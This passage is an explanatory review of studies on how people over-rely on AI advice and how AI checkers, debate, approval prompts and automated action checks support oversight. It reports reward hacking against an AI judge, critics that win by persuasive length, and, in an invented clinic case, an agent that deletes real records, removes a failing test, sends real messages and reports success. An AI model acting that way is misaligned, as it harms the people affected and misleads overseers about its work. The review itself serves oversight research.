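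|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly chose (over-reliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think helped when the AI was wrong, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by seeing wrong advice. It did not improve results across all the questions. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% with the simple designs. This rough estimate suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did not clearly differ.

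Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The direct comparison only partly supports this. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were not significantly lower. People who trusted or liked a system more also did worse when its advice was wrong, but this correlation could also arise because trusting people check less, whatever the design.

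The researchers also tested whether forcing people to think helps some more than others, and the results were mixed. The share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 3% to about 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

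### General disclaimers

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" is much less disruptive than a forced wait, but it is the same under every answer, so it can at best make people more careful in general.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested such lines with 199 students in a databases course at a Canadian university. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

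The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, although their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks and the others 0.14. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the paper's conclusion that disclaimers improved performance is too strong. Students with disclaimers also wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

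The experiment can't show whether disclaimers would also put students off good advice, because the tutor's advice was mostly unhelpful. Bo and colleagues expect that the effect may wear off as people get used to the message. The students wanted citations or guaranteed accuracy instead, and one wanted an assurance that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

A newer study tested a more detailed reminder. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel or services and about sleep. Half saw only the answers. The others also saw source labels and a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete and a suggestion to check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

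People who saw the additions reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41) and found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy (5.20 compared with 5.39), but they were about as willing to follow the advice as the other group. They did not find the screen harder to read. Later in the survey, 42% of them opened a panel with information about sources, compared with 27% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics.

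None of the answers was wrong, so the study can't show whether the reminder helps people catch errors. It also can't separate the reminder's effect from that of the source labels. Copying those labels is questionable because they had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and did not identify the documents behind the answer. In a real chatbot, they could reassure people without giving them anything to check.

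The reason to force people to act is that a passive reminder, like the small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health experiment, may be too easy to ignore.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a 30-second wait on each question worked as well as the three forcing designs did on average in the meal experiment, so that people found the right ingredient on 19 more of every 100 questions where the AI was wrong. Over 100 questions, they would wait 50 minutes. If the AI was wrong on 25 of them, people would get about five more right, or one for every ten minutes of waiting. If it was wrong on only five, they would get about one more right in the same 50 minutes. This estimate ignores any good advice they rejected.

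As AI becomes more accurate, stopping people at every answer becomes harder to justify, unless a mistake would have serious consequences. The same applies to having AI agents ask for approval before each step. Several researchers have tried interrupting people only when they are likely to misjudge the advice.

### Adapting to how much a person trusts the AI

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used people's trust ratings to decide when to intervene. Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Working alone, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

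Each person worked through 30 problems, each in two steps, with a simulated AI that showed its confidence. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The system used this rating to decide what to show with the next problem. One version of the AI was well calibrated and right 71% of the time. Another, which only the graduates saw, was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

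The researchers first checked whether trust affected what people did next, looking only at problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The system then responded to trust ratings below 5 or above 8. When trust was low, it showed three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer and made people wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was high, it showed a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. For example, a counter-explanation could support a diagnosis of laryngitis but add that the location of the pain might point to tonsillitis. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance.

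In other versions, the system only slowed people down. When trust was low, it displayed "AI is thinking…" for ten seconds before showing the advice. When trust was high, it showed the advice and made people wait ten seconds before giving their final answer.

The table shows results for problems where trust was low or high and the person and the AI initially disagreed. "Total inappropriate reliance" is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

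| Trust | What the system did | Who tested it | Targeted error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Graduates and doctors | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Graduates and doctors | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |
| Below 5 | "AI is thinking…" | Graduates | No clear benefit | No clear benefit | No clear benefit |
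| Above 8 | Ten-second wait | Graduates | Over-reliance fell | Fell | Rose |

Showing supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high, in the same session, gave the best results across all disagreements for both graduates and doctors.

Timing seems to matter, because showing the same explanations with every problem worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. With the overconfident AI, graduates with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people who always see explanations also see many misleading ones, and may stop taking them seriously.

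There is less evidence for pauses. The researchers did not test a pause after every answer, so they can't show that pausing only when trust is high works better. They also didn't test pauses with doctors.

The experiments with explanations have weaknesses too. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 graduates, and only some of them ever reported very low or very high trust. When the researchers averaged each person's results and included only people with at least three relevant problems, most comparisons had fewer than ten people. The explanations may also have changed people's later trust ratings, so the low-trust and high-trust problems in one group may not be comparable with those in another.

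A further test replaced the simulated AI with a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Half of the 60 graduates who took part received the adaptive explanations. At low trust, under-reliance was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without. At high trust, over-reliance was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without. Accuracy at these moments of low or high trust was 67.8% with the explanations and 58.4% without. The program asked the model each question ten times and took its explanations from these samples, so it could show a counter-explanation only if at least one sample had reached the other answer, which is itself a sign that the answer is uncertain.

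Chatbot users don't rate their trust after every answer, and they seldom learn right away whether the answer was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate users' trust without asking them, using records such as how often the AI had recently been right. Estimates from their five methods correlated only 0.25 to 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method scored above 0.5 out of 1 on F1, which measures how well a method detects moments of low or high trust and penalizes both misses and false alarms. All five methods also relied on knowing the right answers, so they would be even harder to use in an ordinary chat.

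### How sure people are of themselves

People may accept wrong advice because they trust the AI too much or because they doubt their own correct answer. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to help people match their confidence in their own answers to how often they were right. Participants guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

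In a first study with 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly had higher rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. A second study tested three ways to improve the match, with 241 people and no AI:

- **Think the opposite:** people explained why their guess might be wrong before rating their confidence.
- **Bet:** they could bet up to ten coins on each guess, and the coins later became a cash bonus.
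- **Feedback:** they practised on 20 extra profiles and saw after each one whether they had been too confident or not confident enough.

All three methods raised accuracy, but only thinking the opposite and feedback improved calibration. Thinking the opposite also felt more complex and mentally demanding. People who used none of the methods were the worst calibrated, yet they thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the feedback and thinking-the-opposite groups did.

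The third study added an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 received the feedback training first. They under-relied on the AI less than the others did and gave more accurate final answers, but their over-reliance was not clearly lower.

The trained group's lower under-reliance is weak evidence that they judged the advice better. Ma and colleagues measured reliance in the traditional way, which ignores the answers people give before seeing the AI's advice, so under-reliance also falls when those first answers improve. The trained group did give better first answers, perhaps because they had practised on 20 extra profiles with the solutions. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ clearly.

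The training did make people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing whichever answer, theirs or the AI's, had the higher confidence. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but trained people made more errors than untrained people when the AI's confidence was high and its answer wrong, or its confidence low and its answer right. Many LLMs state far too much confidence on hard questions, so users who learn to be modest about their own answers could end up deferring to an overconfident model. Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before they try to improve the user's.

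### Predicting what a person will do

A program can predict a person's next choice from earlier ones instead of asking about their trust or confidence. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, did this to decide when to show an AI's confidence. They wanted to show it less often because constant signals can annoy people, who may also stop noticing them. In an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people kept over-relying on an AI while a reliability indicator was always on the screen, until an extra alert drew their attention.

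In the task used with the new program, Pred-RC, people saw 60 images of distorted letters and numbers and chose whether to type the characters in each one themselves or leave it to an AI. The AI was good at some styles of image and poor at others, and was right about half the time overall.

Pred-RC estimates the chance that the person will hand over the next image, both with the confidence figure and without it. It compares each estimate with the AI's chance of success:

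Benefit of showing the figure = |r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

Here p is the AI's chance of success, r₀ is the chance that the person hands over the image to the AI without seeing the figure, and r₁ is the chance after seeing it. Pred-RC shows the figure if the benefit is above a chosen threshold. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and Pred-RC predicted that the person would hand over the image 34.9% of the time without the figure and 65.7% of the time with it. The benefit was therefore 0.505 − 0.197 = 0.308. Pred-RC showed the figure, and the person correctly chose the AI.

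Pred-RC learned from the choices of 151 people, and its predictions were right about 82% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada then tested it on 52 others. When a program left out confidence figures at random, people made worse choices as it showed fewer of them. With Pred-RC, showing fewer made little difference.

Pred-RC's predictions could still be badly wrong. One person stopped using the AI after watching it get three images wrong, but two images later Pred-RC put the chance that they would choose the AI at about 96%. Pred-RC also ignores how good the person is at the task. If the AI has an 80% chance of success and the person would certainly succeed, it still steers the person towards the AI. Handing over a task without seeing the result is also different from reading a chatbot's answer and deciding whether to believe it.

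### Questions that make people check less

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether the user would rather install a lock themselves or hire someone. These questions also interrupt people and make them think, but they think about what they want rather than whether the answer is right.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with 180 people on everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each person read three prepared chatbot answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions for each task, and the chatbot's answers then followed the preferences they gave. In one faulty answer, the chatbot respected the user's choice to install a lock themselves but recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

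| Result | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where people named the error | 38% | 30% |

Trust ratings did not differ clearly between the groups. But people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check.

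Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted these people's preferences better and so needed fewer changes to suit their taste. The difference in how often people named the error could be due to chance. A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence of a problem. When the error concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, people accepted 60% of the faulty answers and named the error in 23%. When it concerned another topic, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%.

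Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. People may also look less closely at text that follows their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. People could find the errors by comparing the answer with a list of requirements beside it. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source.

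The researchers propose following the answer with a question that asks people to compare the answer with their requirements. They did not test this, but it would direct people's attention to the answer when they are about to accept it.

### Monitoring users and raising their trust

A system that adapts to users needs information about them. Asking them to rate their trust after every answer would be tiresome, but estimating it instead requires a record of what they accept, reject and check. Simple records worked poorly for Srinivasan and Thomason, which gives developers a reason to collect more data. Fukuchi and Yamada cite earlier attempts to measure trust from eye movements and brain activity. A record of when someone is most easily persuaded would be sensitive even if a company collected it for a good purpose.

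The same methods could also raise trust that ought to be low. In their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason told GPT-4o to write a "convincing" explanation for every option, right or wrong, so a doctor who distrusted the AI could see a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis. The "AI is thinking…" message was also untrue, since no extra reasoning took place. The researchers hoped it would make people take the advice more seriously. It failed, but a more effective version would be deceptive. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot would have reason to reassure doubters and leave out the counter-explanations for people with high trust.

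Srinivasan and Thomason reject such uses and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. They also point out that high trust isn't always a mistake. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, a system that presents arguments against its own advice whenever the person's trust is high could make decisions worse.

An interface can also choose when to slow people down without knowing anything about them. It could ask for a second look whenever an answer contains a drug dose, or when the AI's confidence is low. Ma and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues that adjusted the time people had to decide based on the AI's confidence, to encourage more careful thought when confidence was low. However, a pause triggered by low confidence would not appear when the model is confident but wrong.

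## Can AI help people check AI?

A pause gives people time to check an answer, but they still have to find the evidence and judge it. An AI checker could do much of the searching and comparing for them.

AI developers need such help too. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers and also use ratings to evaluate new models. As answers get harder to check, raters miss more mistakes, and training then rewards answers that only look right. Researchers call the search for better supervision "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight".

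Replacing the raters with an AI judge creates a similar problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The rewards kept rising, but the share of right answers eventually fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is called reward hacking.

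### Sending doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by another Google DeepMind team, tested ways of combining people with an AI checker. The team took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

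The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. split the sentence into factual claims
2. search the web for evidence
3. select word-for-word quotations
4. explain whether the quotations supported each claim
5. give a verdict on the whole sentence

The checker did this 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the checker's final verdict, and the share of attempts that agreed with it was the checker's confidence.

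The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters, who could search the web but had no AI help, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six raters on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

People did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly than by the checker alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which may overstate the gain, but the combined verdicts also beat the checker alone at a range of other cut-offs.

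This kind of routing works only if the checker's confidence falls when the checker is likely to be wrong, and if those cases are easier for people than for the checker.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help people judge the doubtful sentences. Its output could have made people less accurate, because they were already more accurate than the checker on these sentences. Of ten groups of about 72 people each, nine saw different parts of the checker's output and one saw none. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

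| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

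The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but made people much less accurate when it was wrong.

The researchers counted this loss of accuracy as over-reliance. It also occurred when people saw only the overall verdict and a confidence score, even though the score was low for all these sentences and should have made people cautious. Every version also carried warnings that the information could be misleading. When people saw the verdict alone, the loss narrowly missed statistical significance.

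Quotations leave people to reach their own conclusions instead of giving them a verdict to accept. The checker could also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, so its quotations may have been useful even when its verdict was wrong. Search results without selected quotations took the most time of any form of help but did not clearly improve accuracy, perhaps because they gave people too much to read.

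The evidence for showing only search results and quotations is weaker than it appears in the table. This version did better than no help (p = 0.023), but that was one of nine comparisons with no help. This version also did not clearly beat most of the versions that included verdicts.

Bonuses did not prevent over-reliance either. The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people when the checker was wrong. By contrast, higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

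### The benefit disappeared with practice

The researchers then collected enough ratings from people who saw search results and quotations to take majority votes. These were right for 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Unaided people reached 89.3%, but the comparison is not quite fair because their ratings came from the first round, and the later round was open to people who had already practised the task.

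A third round tested people with and without help at the same time. The table shows overall accuracy when people's majority verdicts replaced the checker's on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Earlier rounds | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
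| People with the checker's full output and confidence | – | 88.9% |

Sending doubtful sentences to people still improved accuracy, but the quotations added almost nothing. Unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Those who saw the full output and confidence score were right on 70.0%, so this help made them less accurate.

Much of the earlier gain from quotations may therefore have come from practice. Experienced raters may find the same evidence themselves. Some of the improvement could also have other causes, such as weaker raters leaving the pool. Either way, a developer who tests a checker with beginners can't assume it will help the same people months later.

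### Seeing the AI's answer before the evidence

People may judge evidence differently once they know the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer and reasoning by GPT-4 (2023) and researched the question on the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

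Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without the list, and neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer. The list may have been too weak to help, because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would guide a non-expert well.

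Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This also happened among people who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

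The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because no group did the research first and saw GPT-4's answer afterwards. Some questions may have been easy to get wrong after a web search. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, so seeing GPT-4's answers didn't clearly make people less accurate overall.

Still, confirmation bias would help explain why showing quotations without a verdict worked better in the DeepMind experiment, since people who don't know the checker's conclusion can't look for evidence to support it.

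### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for mistakes in another AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

More recent evidence comes mostly from experiments where the judge is also an AI. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. Adding a critic improved the judgments for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

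The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment can't show how people would respond. But it suggests a useful critique should give the reader something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

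AI critics can also learn to mislead. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and fell much less as training continued. But in early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. A critic trained to convince people might learn to exploit their weaknesses in the same way.

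People don't always act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. When a planted error was compared with a correct rating, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time. But they adopted the AI's rating in only 16% of the cases where it was correct. Seldom changing their minds protects experts from a checker's mistakes, but it also limits how much a good checker can help them.

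### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, sometimes after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o (2024) and sometimes after talking to a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side.

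Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. People with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. People's confidence estimates were also better after debates than with the adviser, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 (lower is better). Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

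The comparison favours debate because the study's adviser was wrong half the time, which real advisers seldom are. Judging from the study's figures, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of sessions, well above their accuracy with debates. The adviser would need to be right only a little over 70% of the time to match debate.

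In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than having a modern model argue for its preferred answer. In their own experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall.

A larger study with newer debaters found a benefit similar to that in the COVID-19 study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, recruiting roughly equal numbers with right and wrong beliefs about each topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, again assigned a side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

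The debate group improved more partly because it started lower. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each. Combining several people's answers after a debate, and giving more weight to confident ones, gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help.

The same debates had less consistent effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. So developers can't assume a debate format that works for human judges will also work for AI judges, or the reverse.

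Debate also gives people more to read, because it presents both sides. In the DeepMind experiment, the two opposing outputs contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. They caused no clear over-reliance, but they also didn't help people when the checker was right. The checker had not been trained to argue both sides, so one that argued better might have helped more.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

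An AI checker won't catch a model's error if it makes the same error itself, and its agreement may even make the answer look more reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

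Models may share fewer errors when they write their own answers, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, than when they answer multiple-choice questions, because those leave only a few ways to be wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will accept the same false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

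Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, 1% of false claims would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models of the same family using one method, 4.2% would get past both. With 0.26, the average for different families, 3.3% would.

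Using a checker from another family therefore helps a little in this example, but a more accurate checker could help more. If each model accepted only 5% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 2.0% of the time, even with the higher correlation. In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors than same-family pairs by one method and slightly more by another.

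A different type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, another kind of AI judge. The LLMs also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one judge to another helped little.

Asking both models about a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that it is greater, they must share a mistake. But if both label only the false statement as true, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

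Web searches can expose some of these shared errors. This matters in the DeepMind study, where the checker and the model it checked were both versions of Gemini.

Even so, sending only low-confidence cases to people misses the checker's confident mistakes. The checker was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. It made the other 125 mistakes with higher confidence, so nobody reviewed them. They account for about three-quarters of the errors left in the best result, 91.3%.

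Sending people all the confident cases too would have lowered overall accuracy, because the checker judged those sentences more accurately than they did. Developers could instead ask experts to review a random sample of the confident verdicts. This would show how common such mistakes are, but it would correct only the ones in the sample.

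## What changes when the AI carries out a long task?

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. A chatbot user can read the whole reply, but someone who asks an agent to write software may come back hours later to a short report and hundreds of steps they never saw. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that they have to judge both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. An agent could write a perfect program but delete a colleague's file in the process, and the developer couldn't discover the deletion by checking the program.

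Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200. These figures are too low for agents that notice and fix their own mistakes, as they often do, but a good start is still weak evidence of how a long task will end.

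### One coding task

Suppose the manager of a small clinic tells an agent: "Some patients get the same appointment reminder twice. Fix this, and clear out the old test records." The agent works for two hours, takes 200 actions and reports that it has fixed the problem and that all tests pass. In this invented case, four things have gone wrong:

- The new rule allows one reminder per patient per day, so a patient with two appointments hears about only one.
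- Some of the deleted "test" records belonged to real patients.
- The agent removed a test that failed after its changes.
- It sent a trial reminder to real patients.

The table shows what the manager could catch with each common interface feature.

| Feature | What it could catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The one-a-day rule, if the plan states it | Anything the agent decides later |
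| Approving single actions | The deletion, if the prompt shows which records will go | The faulty rule, if it is spread over several ordinary edits |
| Progress log | The deletion and the trial reminder, possibly too late | Details buried among 200 entries |
| Checkpoints, where the agent stops for review | The deletion, if the agent has to stop before changing patient records | Mistakes at points where nobody planned a stop |
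| Summary of changes to the code | The missing test | The deletion and the reminder, which aren't part of the code |
| Automatic tests | Faults that someone wrote a test for | Same-day appointments, if no test covers them |
| Undo | Nothing, but it can restore the code, and the records if there is a backup | The reminder, which nobody can unsend |

The faulty rule is easiest to fix in the plan, where the manager can correct one sentence before any work begins. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft interface of the same name that lets users edit the plan first and then tracks progress by counting completed steps. But a completed step may still contain a mistake.

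Most agent actions can be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). At that rate, a task with 200 actions would include one or two. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on the few that can't.

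### Why people stop reading approval prompts

An approval prompt makes people pause, like the cognitive forcing designs described earlier, but it may do so hundreds of times in one session. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Plans come up less often and deal with what the user wants, though people may reject them because of taste as well as errors.

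A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a test with 1,053 paid participants doing coding work. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

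This fall fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. But habituation during the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit from other software, failed to understand the command, or taken less care because the project wasn't theirs.

An automated check, which uses another model to review each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most confirmation prompts with the check by default. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security results.

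The check is weaker when an agent goes slightly beyond a real request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind in an earlier test. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In the clinic example, it might let the agent delete patients' records because the manager had asked the agent to clear some out.

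Prompts can also be unhelpful to people who do read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, because prompts typically show a command, not its effect on the files. The clinic manager could judge "Delete 300 patient records, 40 of them with appointments this month", but probably not the code that does it.

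### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom do the job themselves also lose the skills they need to take over.

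Coding agents create the same difficulty. As they improve, dangerous commands become rarer, and people have less reason to read each approval prompt. People who write less code themselves may also become worse at reviewing it. Having an automated check approve actions doesn't remove the problem, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge unusual cases with little recent practice. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if an automatic alarm stopped working properly, and the same question applies to this check.

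Records of code review show a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

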